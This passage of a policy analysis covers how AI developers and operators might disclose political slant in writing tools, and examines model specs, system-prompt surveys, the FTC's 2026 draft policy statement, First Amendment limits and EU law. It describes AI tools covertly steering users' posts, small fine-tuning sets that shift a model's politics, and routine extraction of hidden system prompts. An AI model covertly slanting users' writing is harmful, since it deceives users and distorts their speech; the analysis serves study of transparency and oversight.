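The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The company also removed most of its detailed guidance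 on style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, business customers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that, despite the new headings, the order of authority is essentially the same. He describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. Rules are more useful to someone checking a writing tool, because it is easier to show that a model broke a rule than that it showed poor character. However, Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. Tax debates raise many hard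 cases, such as how much space to give an argument that most economists doubt.

OpenAI also states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). A slanted answer therefore doesn't show that OpenAI misdescribed its aims.

For the social network with the tax button, the main question is what the developer requires of its business customers, and OpenAI requires very little. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promised users of the company's own products transparency about "the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, and more transparency when the company adapts that behaviour significantly, for example through system messages. It encouraged business customers to follow the same principle but did not require them to. This passage was one of the "red-line principles" that Mowshowitz found unchanged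 in 2026, so it presumably still applies.

OpenAI offered two reassurances. The first was that users can always get a "transparent experience" from its own products, but someone who doesn't know that the tax button is slanted has no reason to go elsewhere. The second was that customers who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out in an open market, but users won't leave a product because of steering they never notice. The Spec acknowledges that users may not know about the instructions an operator has added, and that operators may not know about OpenAI's.

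An earlier version of the Spec let business customers customise a model but barred them from feigning neutrality while secretly pushing an agenda, and OpenAI could restrict or revoke their access if they did, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. Of the developers' published rules, this comes closest to covering the tax example. But it only bans businesses from deceiving users and does not require them to disclose the steering. If the social network describes its button only as a way to "improve" a post, it is debatable whether it has feigned neutrality. OpenAI would also have to discover the steering first, and fine-tuning or a source filter would be harder to spot than a line in a prompt.

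### Cards, sources and scores

A model card is a short document that describes how a company made a model, what it is for and how it performed in tests. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare it to a nutrition label. Many developers already publish one, but there is no standard format. According to Neumann and colleagues' review, cards usually leave out the system prompt. If the social network published a card for its button, readers would learn which model it had chosen, and someone could look up the model's slant or test for it. Readers would still not learn that the operator chose the model for its slant rather than its price.

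A list of training sources is mainly useful to researchers. It can show what kinds of text went into a model, but not which way that text leaned. Ceron and colleagues had to use a classifier to find that out. The list would be least informative about the fine-tuning in the tax example. Phan and colleagues substantially changed a small model's political behaviour with roughly 1,000 prompts, so an operator could steer a model with a set of examples that takes up one line in a long list. An entry such as "1,000 edited social media posts" would be accurate but wouldn't show which side the edits favoured, so researchers would need the examples themselves.

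Disclosing the sources that the tool looks up is a separate task. A list of blocked sites would show readers what the tool filters out, and a journalist could check it in an afternoon. A list of permitted sites would reveal less, because readers would have to notice which research groups were missing.

Slant scores are the only disclosure in the table that would detect all four methods, including the choice of a slanted model, and they would also detect unintended slant. But the score has to cover the right topic and task. Suppose the tool favours opponents of the tax rise by 60 points and treats every other subject evenly. Its average slant would be 0.4 points across 150 topics, the number in Anthropic's even-handedness test. Publishing results by topic would reveal the slant only if the test had enough prompts on each topic, and Anthropic's had nine pairs of prompts per topic. The test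 would also have to measure the tool's rewrites, not its stated opinions.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think benchmarks are not ready to become a general legal requirement, because studies have found persistent flaws in how well they measure what they are meant to. They suggest using benchmarks instead to support claims that companies already make. The social network would then have to publish a test result only if it advertised its button as balanced, so operators might avoid making that claim.

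### Saying it outright

The easiest disclosure to understand would be a plain statement of political aims, such as "This tool is designed to favour lower taxes." A user could read it in seconds and decide whether to use the tool. The statement would apply however the operator produced the slant, so switching from an instruction to fine-tuning wouldn't avoid it. It is also close to what the FTC has proposed, although whether the US government can compel it is disputed.

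The statement depends on the operator knowing its aim and admitting it. An operator that sincerely believed it was making posts more accurate about economics might see nothing to declare. The guideline that biased X's explanations may be a real example, since it never mentioned politics. Operators could also use vague phrases such as "We believe in economic freedom", which hints at a position on tax but commits the operator to nothing an auditor could test.

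A notice beside each suggestion would give users the same information as they write, and it would be hard to miss, at least at first. But the warnings in the autocomplete experiment did not stop the suggestions from shifting users' opinions. A fixed notice also would not describe individual edits. Users might learn from it that the tool favours lower taxes, but not that it has just removed their best argument for a tax rise.

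### What users say they want

Neumann, Pi and Singh asked 109 English-speaking participants about system prompts after explaining what they were and showing real examples. Only 12% had been completely unaware that such instructions existed. When the participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks, biased worldviews received the most. One participant wrote that on politics or psychology they would be "very curious to know if ideological shaping was occurring".

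The most widely cited result is that 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF use it as evidence of strong public support. The figure combines 67.9% who definitely wanted transparency with 21.1% who wanted it only in some situations, such as legal, medical or financial advice. Even a random sample of 109 people would have a margin of error of about six points, and these participants used AI a lot, 44% of them at least daily. They also didn't have to give anything up to get the transparency they said they wanted, and the survey can't show how many would open a system prompt if a company published it.

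Despite the support for transparency, only 27% of responses favoured publishing the full prompt, though this was still the most popular format. Another 23% favoured a summary. People looking through the settings tended to want the full text, while those starting a new chat preferred a summary. The most popular times to receive the information were at first use (60%), after an update (55%) and on demand in the settings (55%).

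The researchers therefore propose tiered disclosure. Users would see a brief guide to a prompt's priorities, with the full text a few clicks away. "Prompt cards" would explain what each company in the chain had added and why, and a change log would record who altered the prompt and when. In the tax example, the guide might read "this tool stresses the economic effects of tax". Someone independent would have to compare the guide with the full prompt, because an operator could easily write a summary milder than the instruction.

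### Objections and replies

Companies often treat prompts as trade secrets, since a good one takes work to write. But Anthropic and xAI publish theirs and still compete with companies that don't. Secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to. Neumann and colleagues' review found that researchers consistently report high success in extracting hidden prompts. Of the 202 general-purpose prompts that the survey team analysed, 170 came from community collections on GitHub, several of them devoted to leaks. A rival can probably already get a popular assistant's prompt, while an ordinary user is unlikely to look for it. The case for secrecy is stronger for fine-tuning examples, which may be expensive to produce and would help a competitor copy the product.

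Publication could also make a system easier to manipulate, because someone who knows exactly how an assistant guards against dangerous requests has a better chance of getting round those safeguards. In the survey, 73% of participants considered security risks a valid argument against publishing prompts, 57% said the same of misuse, and 40% worried that people would use the prompts as political weapons. Most participants still wanted transparency. An operator could withhold the security instructions and publish the rest, since instructions on how to discuss tax, for example, don't protect against attacks. But the operator could also hide instructions of that kind in the withheld passages, so somebody outside the company would have to read the full version.

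A third worry is that nobody will read the disclosures. The nine Anthropic prompts in the survey team's collection averaged about 11,700 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, and few people will read that much before asking for help with a post. But they may not need to, because if one researcher or journalist reads a prompt closely and finds something wrong, everyone else can hear about it. This works well for Claude and Grok, which attract people like Willison, but it may not work for a small social network's writing tool, whose prompt could be public for years without anyone reading it carefully.

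False reassurance is the most serious objection, because it could leave users worse off than no disclosure would. People who learn that an operator has published a balanced-looking prompt may become less wary, even though the slant comes from the underlying model. In their review, Neumann and colleagues suggest pairing the prompt with evidence of behaviour. An operator would also publish test results for the product running on that prompt, and would repeat the tests after a significant change. This would cost more than posting a text file. The operator would also need some way to confirm that the published prompt was the one in use, and publishing it automatically would be better than relying on staff to remember.

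Disclosure only to auditors or researchers would answer the first two objections and part of the fourth. These reviewers could see the full prompt, the fine-tuning examples and the list of blocked sources under a duty of confidentiality, then report whether the operator's public description was fair. Two schemes already involve limited disclosure. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers give evaluators the system prompt and a specification of intended behaviour. US government buyers can accept a system prompt as evidence that a model meets federal neutrality rules, and may ask a vendor what it has added to another company's model. Neumann and colleagues found that neither scheme requires a record of later changes to the prompt, which is a serious gap.

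With private disclosure, users would have to trust an auditor's verdict without seeing the evidence, and outsiders couldn't find what the auditor had missed. The researchers who traced the abortion bias on X didn't need permission because the instructions were public. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the prompt, except for genuine security instructions, and share the fine-tuning examples and internal records only with auditors.

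Even full access might not reveal why the social network picked a model that was already slanted. If nobody there wrote down the reason, the records would show only that it had bought a model that met its needs. An auditor could test the models the company had rejected. If several were as cheap and capable but treated both sides of the tax debate more evenly, the choice would look suspicious, though that wouldn't prove the company's motive.

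## United States: undisclosed steering as consumer deception, and the free-speech limits

Congress has never passed a law requiring AI companies to disclose viewpoint steering, so the main federal attempt to police it relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it probably affects what people buy or do. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out that the FTC doesn't have to prove that any particular person was fooled.

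The FTC has already used this rule against AI companies. It acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, against Evolv over its weapons scanners, and against Workado over the accuracy of its detector for AI-written text. Each company had made a specific claim that the FTC could check. Under the policy it proposed on 1 July 2026, the FTC could also pursue a company that secretly gave its system a political aim, even if the company had never explicitly promised neutrality.

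### An order aimed at state laws

The proposal began as part of a dispute over who regulates AI. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks a single national AI policy in place of differing state laws. It directed the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency had 90 days to do so, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. As the March deadline approached, the technology think tank TechFreedom (2026) wrote to the FTC, asking it to take public comments before issuing anything.

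The FTC did so more than three months late. Its commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments on a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The FTC published the draft on 7 July in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (91 FR 41638), and the public had until 31 July to respond. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version or brought a case based on the draft.

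### The FTC's argument

The draft builds its case in five steps:

1. AI companies sell their products as problem-solvers. In doing so they represent, openly or by implication, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible" within technical and resource limits. The FTC cites slogans such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Consumers trust these systems. The FTC cites a figure that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.
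3. They therefore have no reason to expect a hidden ideological objective, and a company that adds one without telling them is likely to deceive them. The FTC suggests that a company might want to correct "historical injustices", avoid inflammatory answers under public pressure, or promote its employees' politics.
4. The motive doesn't matter. A company that steers its system to comply with a state law can deceive people just as much as one that does it for profit.
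5. Disclosure can prevent the deception, because people who know about the objective no longer expect something else.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* explains that a company could not bury the disclosure in its terms of service or fine print. The further a system departs from what users would expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. An FTC summary adds that the company must make clear it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

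Under the draft's theory, hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of their technical limits, generally raise no problem. The FTC also exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect. It accepts that systems often pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. The theory concerns design decisions, so it probably wouldn't cover a lean that a model absorbed from lopsided web text. But a company that knew about such a lean and still advertised its assistant as neutral could face an ordinary deception case.

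The writing tool from the previous section, which quietly turns users' posts against a tax rise, is close to an ideal case for the FTC. Users want a better version of their own post, and the operator has substituted a different aim. Publishing the system prompt on GitHub probably wouldn't be enough disclosure, because few users would see it. The Grok edit of May 2025 is less clear-cut because xAI said that an employee had acted without authority, so it could argue that the company had no hidden aim to disclose.

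### The case for the proposal

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, supports the draft. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that people increasingly rely on AI answers without looking at the sources. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and people who see an AI summary above their search results click on its cited sources only 1% of the time. Someone who never opens the sources is unlikely to notice that a company has filtered them.

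FDD mainly complains that the FTC overlooked foreign governments that publish propaganda in bulk so that AI systems will absorb or cite it. It wants companies to label answers that rely heavily on state-controlled media from adversaries such as China, Russia and Iran. It compares this to the FTC's endorsement guides, which tell people who recommend a product to reveal their connection to the seller. Such a label has a clear advantage over one for ideology, because the ownership of a news outlet is usually documented and nobody has to decide whether the answer is true. The label would work reasonably well for sources that an assistant retrieves and cites. But it would be very difficult to apply to training text, because a developer usually can't tell which of billions of documents shaped a particular answer.

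In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) criticises the proposal but offers a stronger defence of the FTC's basic idea. Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's Office of Policy Planning writing in a personal capacity, agrees that consumers who use AI for important decisions deserve to know when a company has designed it to pursue an objective they wouldn't expect. He also endorses the exclusion of hallucinations, the rule against fine print and the principle that a good motive is no defence. However, he objects that the FTC has assumed most of what it would need to prove.

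### What do consumers expect?

Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, if an implied claim isn't reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, the agency needs outside evidence that consumers take the advertisement to make that claim. This evidence might come from a survey or a copy test, in which people look at an advertisement and report what they think it means. The 2026 draft includes no such evidence. Sayyed objects that it instead combines slogans from several companies into one promise that the whole industry has supposedly made.

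Many of the slogans may also be puffery, the legal term for vague boasts that no reasonable person takes literally. "Meet your thinking partner", for example, is hard to prove false. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the slogans differ. xAI offers "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Consumers who see both have some reason to think the companies are making different products.

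The 90% figure doesn't fill the gap. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) traces it to a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. People might skip checking because they trust Claude's neutrality, but they might also be busy or not care much about the answer. The 8.7% figure presumably also leaves out anyone who looked the answer up elsewhere.

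Existing research gives mixed support to an FTC case for deception. The Hoover Institution and system-prompt surveys suggest that many people already see or fear bias in AI, which makes them harder to mislead about it, although neither covered what consumers expect when they choose an assistant. The autocomplete experiments support the FTC's case, since most participants missed a heavy slant. People may expect AI to be biased in general and still not notice bias in a particular sentence they are reading.

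The FTC would also have to show that the omission matters to consumers. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a strong warning about bias made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, which is some evidence that it matters. A survey designed to test this would be better evidence. It could show people real advertisements, ask whether they think the company has told its assistant to favour one side, and then ask whether learning that it had would change which product they used. The FTC can also order companies to hand over information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Sayyed suggests using that power to find out whether secret steering is happening, since the main evidence in the draft is a single news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

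Szóka and colleagues doubt that the government needs to act at all, because consumers can put the same question to several assistants, compare the answers and switch. This is their least convincing argument, since the tests described earlier show that slant often appears only across many matched questions, which few consumers will ask. Sayyed concedes that having alternatives doesn't protect people from a practice that is undisclosed and hard to detect.

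### Can the FTC police a claim of balance without judging the answers?

Szóka and colleagues argue more persuasively from the FTC's history. In 2004 the activist group MoveOn asked the agency to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the Republican chairman, declined, saying there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". Encyclopedia publishers had made bolder promises. In 1922 the Encyclopedia Americana promised accuracy and fairness without political or religious bias, yet the FTC's cases against encyclopedia publishers concerned their sales methods.

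When the FTC has acted over the contents of a publication, it has needed claims that were easy to disprove. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), it sued the seller of a book about diabetes. The court would not weigh the book's medical theories, but it found two misleading claims in the advertising. The advertisements said the book's programme had nothing to do with changing one's diet, though part of it was about diet. They also said science had proven the programme could reverse diabetes in 28 days, when nobody had tested it. Szóka and colleagues conclude that the FTC cannot police claims of objectivity without also policing objectivity.

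That is true of a claim such as "our answers are fair", but some claims are about how a company built its product. Suppose the operator of the tax tool advertises "we never tell our AI to favour a side", but uses a system prompt to instruct the model to emphasise the harm that taxes do to jobs. An investigator can compare the advertisement with the prompt without taking a view on taxes. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to claims of this kind, such as a claim that a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to.

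This narrower rule would suit writing tools better than chatbots, because others can test a company's promise to preserve a writer's meaning, while nobody can say which answer to a question about marriage or abortion is "best". The rule would also leave a large gap, because an operator could avoid it by never describing how it instructs its model. That is why the FTC wants to infer a promise from marketing in general.

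### One-sided examples

Nearly all of the draft's examples of ideological steering involve the left. It refers to "so-called 'equity'" and to correcting historical injustices. The draft exempts refusals made for cybersecurity, but Sayyed points out that a user whose request triggers an undisclosed safety rule also fails to get what they asked for. Consumers may well expect safety rules and not political ones, but the FTC should then produce evidence of that difference. He recommends a test that would apply to any undisclosed objective, whatever its politics, if it defeated an expectation that consumers can be shown to have.

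Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF expect the FTC to enforce the policy as unevenly as it wrote it. They report that the FTC investigated none of several episodes in which Grok seemed to reflect someone's deliberate choice, including the "white genocide" answers and a period when it praised Musk extravagantly. Meanwhile, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. That dispute also involved military uses of AI, so it is weak evidence about how the FTC would enforce a consumer rule. But the Grok episodes were well known, and the FTC could have cited them in its draft to show that the principle applied to everyone.

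### The dispute over Colorado

The FTC names one state law, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, that might push companies into deception. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the agency as saying that the act requires companies to "avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts in various contexts". A disparate impact is a worse result for one group, such as women or an ethnic minority, even if nobody intended it. The FTC reasons that a company might secretly make its system less accurate to avoid liability. It concludes that federal law preempts, or overrides, such a state law to the extent that they conflict.

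The original act required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. But Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed it when the FTC released the draft. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, and excludes systems that aren't intended for such uses. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use their systems must notify the people affected. If someone sues over discrimination under existing state law, the new act determines how to divide fault between the developer and the business.

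The FTC is right that the law creates pressure, since a developer that could be liable for discrimination has a reason to adjust its product. But the law applies to a tool that screens job applicants, and has little to do with how a chatbot discusses abortion or taxes. The FTC also assumes that less discrimination means less accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center disputes this in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, saying it contradicts more than a decade of research. Amazon, for instance, abandoned a recruiting tool after finding it was biased against women. Correcting such a tool might make it worse at imitating past hiring decisions but better at finding good employees, so whether it becomes more accurate depends on what it is supposed to predict.

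The preemption claim has a more basic flaw. A state law conflicts with a federal one if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress intended. Sayyed observes that a company could follow Colorado's law and tell its customers so. By the FTC's own reasoning, that disclosure would prevent the deception and so remove the conflict. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) goes further, arguing that a company that ignores a state consumer-protection law is more likely to be deceiving people than one that obeys it.

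Sayyed and the joint commenters both accept the much smaller remaining point that obeying a state law is no excuse for lying to customers. The FTC could say this without claiming to override any state law.

Some opponents of the draft share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) warns that companies can't build fifty versions of the same model, so the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone. But R Street wants Congress to solve that problem, and says that judging whether ideology has distorted an AI system's output would open "a real Pandora's Box". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other civil rights groups signed, urges the FTC to withdraw the draft.

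### How much force a policy statement has

A policy statement announces how an agency intends to use powers it already has. It can't create a new duty or cancel a state law, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls it the least binding tool available to the FTC. A binding rule about deceptive practices would require a slow procedure with advance notice, informal hearings and court review. Even then, according to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the FTC could not set national standards for AI output, because Congress has never given it that power. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency that enforces it.

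Another agency, the Federal Communications Commission, tried to turn a policy statement into an obligation and failed. In 2005 it issued a statement of principles for an open internet, and three years later it relied on those principles to order Comcast to change its treatment of file-sharing traffic. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that "policy statements are just that—statements of policy" and threw out the order.

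Companies may still change their behaviour, because an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, and a developer can't easily tell which objectives the agency would call ideological. The FTC admits that the line "may be difficult to draw". The joint commenters therefore describe the draft as jawboning, the use of official pressure to get private companies to do what the government couldn't legally order. They cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a state commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. The comparison is imperfect, because the commission named particular books and the police followed up on its notices, while the FTC has so far named no answer that it wants changed.

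### The constitutional test

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as suppress it. A law that regulates speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. For a disclosure duty, it therefore matters whether the First Amendment protects the design of an AI system and whether the disclosure qualifies for an easier test.

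The Supreme Court came closest to answering the first question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social networks could remove or demote posts, partly because officials thought the companies were biased against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but its majority said that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects and arranges the posts in a feed, and that a government may not "un-bias" private expression it considers unbalanced.

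The Court has not decided whether this protection extends to AI. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about posts to a language model. The ACLU (2026) takes the middle position that the First Amendment protects only some uses of AI models. Barrett's question creates a problem for regulators, because deliberate steering most calls for disclosure but also has the best claim to protection. A slant that nobody chose is weakly protected, if at all, because it expresses nobody's message, while a company that deliberately tells its model to argue against a tax rise looks much more like a newspaper editor.

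The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, and some compelled disclosures face a more lenient test than other compelled speech. That test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state could require him to say so. Under this test, the government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

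*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows how easily a disclosure can fail this test. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court ruled that the notice didn't qualify because it described the state's services rather than the centres' own and concerned a highly controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no medical licence, which was a plain fact about their own service. The Court ruled against that requirement too, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical risk of confusion. The FTC has the same problem, since it has no survey of what consumers believe and mostly describes what AI companies "might" do.

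A more recent ruling, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), is closer to AI. California required large social networks to report to the state how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state defended this as transparency about a commercial product, but the federal appeals court for the western states held that the reports would force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found this part of the law probably unconstitutional. The court suggested that the state could inform consumers less intrusively, for example by having companies disclose whether they moderated a category without having to define it.

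### Three disclosure duties

A duty to publish system prompts has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, because the text already exists and the company doesn't have to write anything, take a side or describe its own beliefs. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think the FTC's draft is unconstitutional, but they believe a prompt requirement might be acceptable even if the First Amendment protects the prompt's wording.

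The best counterargument is that a prompt resembles an editor's private instructions to reporters. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court let a libel plaintiff ask about a programme's editorial process. But it added that a law exposing that process to examination merely to satisfy curiosity or serve some general public interest would be unconstitutional. A state would therefore need a more specific reason than openness, and preventing deception is the obvious one. The state would also be safer requiring every large operator to disclose its full prompt, except for security instructions, because a law covering only the passages about politics would single out political speech.

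A duty to publish a test score is riskier. The score depends heavily on who chooses the topics, as the earlier example of the invented assistant showed, even though it looks like a fact. If a state chose the test, the company would be publishing the state's opinion of its product along with the number. The joint commenters quote a legal analysis in Lawfare, which finds that laws requiring "assessments of possible bias" are harder to defend than laws requiring facts such as the sources of training data.

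A state could reduce the risk by requiring companies to disclose the raw results, broken down by topic, and the name of whoever designed the test. Limiting the duty to companies that advertise balance, as the joint commenters suggest, would be safer still, since the FTC has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims.

A duty to declare one's ideology would probably fail because it would require a company to describe its own values on contested subjects, which is close to what the court objected to in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The FTC's version is worse in one respect, because it asks companies to "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". A developer that trains its model to discuss race carefully may believe that this produces better answers, but it would have to call its product inferior by a standard it rejects. A federal appeals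 court struck down a rule about minerals from war zones in 2015 for a similar reason, objecting that it forced a company "to publicly condemn itself".

The wording matters, though. "We are a progressive company" professes a belief, while "We instruct this tool to favour lower taxes" describes how someone configured a product and can be checked against the prompt. Whether such a statement is also "uncontroversial" depends on whether that word refers to the statement's subject or its accuracy. Any statement about taxes or abortion would fail the first test, but this one could pass the second. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the same appeals court that later decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* wrote that a factual statement doesn't become controversial merely because it has some connection to a controversial issue. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

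Companies can choose to make such a statement in their own words, and Sayyed relies on this when he argues that a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC. The FTC could also argue that its policy compels nothing, because a company can stop steering or stop making misleading claims instead of disclosing. But under the draft, ordinary marketing implies a promise of the best possible output. A company could hardly sell an assistant without making that promise, so if it wants to keep steering, it has to disclose that in practice.

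### State and federal bills

No US law in force appears to specifically require companies to disclose viewpoint steering. The laws that EPIC describes in states including Utah, Washington and California mostly require companies to disclose that AI is involved in a decision or that content is AI-generated. Utah's 2024 law, for example, requires many businesses that use a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine if a customer asks. Users of the tax tool would learn nothing about its political slant from such a notice, and in the experiments described earlier, labels of this kind didn't make AI text less persuasive.

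California's AB 2013 comes somewhat closer by requiring developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. But it doesn't require them to explain which way the data leans or why they chose it, and it doesn't cover system prompts, because they aren't training data.

A bill on undisclosed steering may exist. State legislators introduced about 1,400 AI bills in the first half of 2026, according to EPIC, after more than 1,200 in 2025. More than 80% of the bills fail to become law, and most deal with narrow subjects such as deepfakes or computer science lessons. The existing federal measures on political bias, Executive Order 14319 and a proposed purchasing rule, concern AI that the government buys.

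The JAWBONE Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026 by Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, would protect companies' choices instead of exposing them. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the bill recognises that providers of AI systems that enable speech have a right to "independent editorial judgment". They say it would allow lawsuits against federal officials who coerce those providers into adding, changing or removing what their systems generate. An AI company could try to use such a law against an FTC official who threatened it over a slanted assistant, but a court would first have to decide whether enforcing a rule against deception counts as coercion.

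## European Union: what the AI Act and the Digital Services Act cover

Neither of the European Union's two main technology laws mentions viewpoint slant. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI models and the products built on them. The Digital Services Act of 2022, or DSA, regulates online services and places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. After their experiments with rewriting tools, Tsirtsis and colleagues reviewed both laws and concluded that biasing users' posts is problematic but "still legal", and that existing rules are "powerless" to reduce the risk.

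Suppose a very large social network offers a button that rewrites users' posts to improve them. The button runs on another company's model, and its rewrites favour gun control and abortion rights more than the drafts did. Nobody at the network asked for this, though some provisions would apply differently if somebody had.

| Provision | Does it cover the tilt? | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
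| AI Act, Article 5 | Only in an extreme case | Stop offering the tool | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | It covers the tool, not the tilt | Tell users it is AI and mark its output | 2 August 2026 (marking by older systems: 2 December 2026) |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Perhaps, in the developer's records | Document the model and its tests | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Doubtful | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 2 August 2025 |
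| AI Act, Annex III | Only if the provider means to sway votes | Manage risks, test for bias, allow human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Probably | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Four months after designation |
| DSA, Article 37 | Indirectly | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Four months after designation |
| DSA, Article 40 | Probably | Give researchers data | Four months after designation |

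### The AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, which put a model or an AI product on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Here the network is the provider of the button, and the developer is the provider of the model. Someone who uses the button in their spare time to post about gun control has no duties under the Act.

Article 5 bans a short list of AI practices. One is the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if significant harm is likely. Tsirtsis and colleagues don't discuss this ban. An accidental tilt would probably fall outside it, because nobody chose a manipulative technique. A secret instruction to favour gun control comes closer, since it could lead people to publish posts they only half agree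 with. But a regulator would still have to show significant harm, and it is hard to describe a slightly warmer post about gun control as significant harm. When legislators reopened Article 5 in 2026, they added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of children, or of anyone without their consent, but nothing about political influence.

Article 50, on transparency, first requires that people be made aware they are interacting with an AI system. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) counts a single prompt followed by a single reply as an interaction, so this duty probably covers an "improve my post" button. The Commission excludes autocomplete, so the kind of tool that shifted writers' opinions in the autocomplete experiments would not need even this notice.

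Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. Correcting grammar is exempt, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, but paraphrasing that changes meaning, style or structure is not. Slant tests could therefore help show whether a tool is exempt. The network might argue that its button only polishes posts and so needs no marks, but that argument would be hard to sustain if an auditor showed that the button shifts posts towards gun control. However, the network could then comply by adding the mark without removing the slant, and readers wouldn't see the mark unless they ran a detection tool.

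Tools on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. In June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps. Companies that don't follow it must show that their own methods are equally adequate.

Article 50 also requires deployers to label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Private users aren't deployers, and a newspaper columnist who checked a rewrite before publishing it would probably be exempt, so few posts would need a label. Tsirtsis and colleagues think platforms will rarely have this duty. X's "Explain this post" might be an exception because no human reviews Grok's explanations,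 although it is debatable whether text shown to one user on request counts as published.

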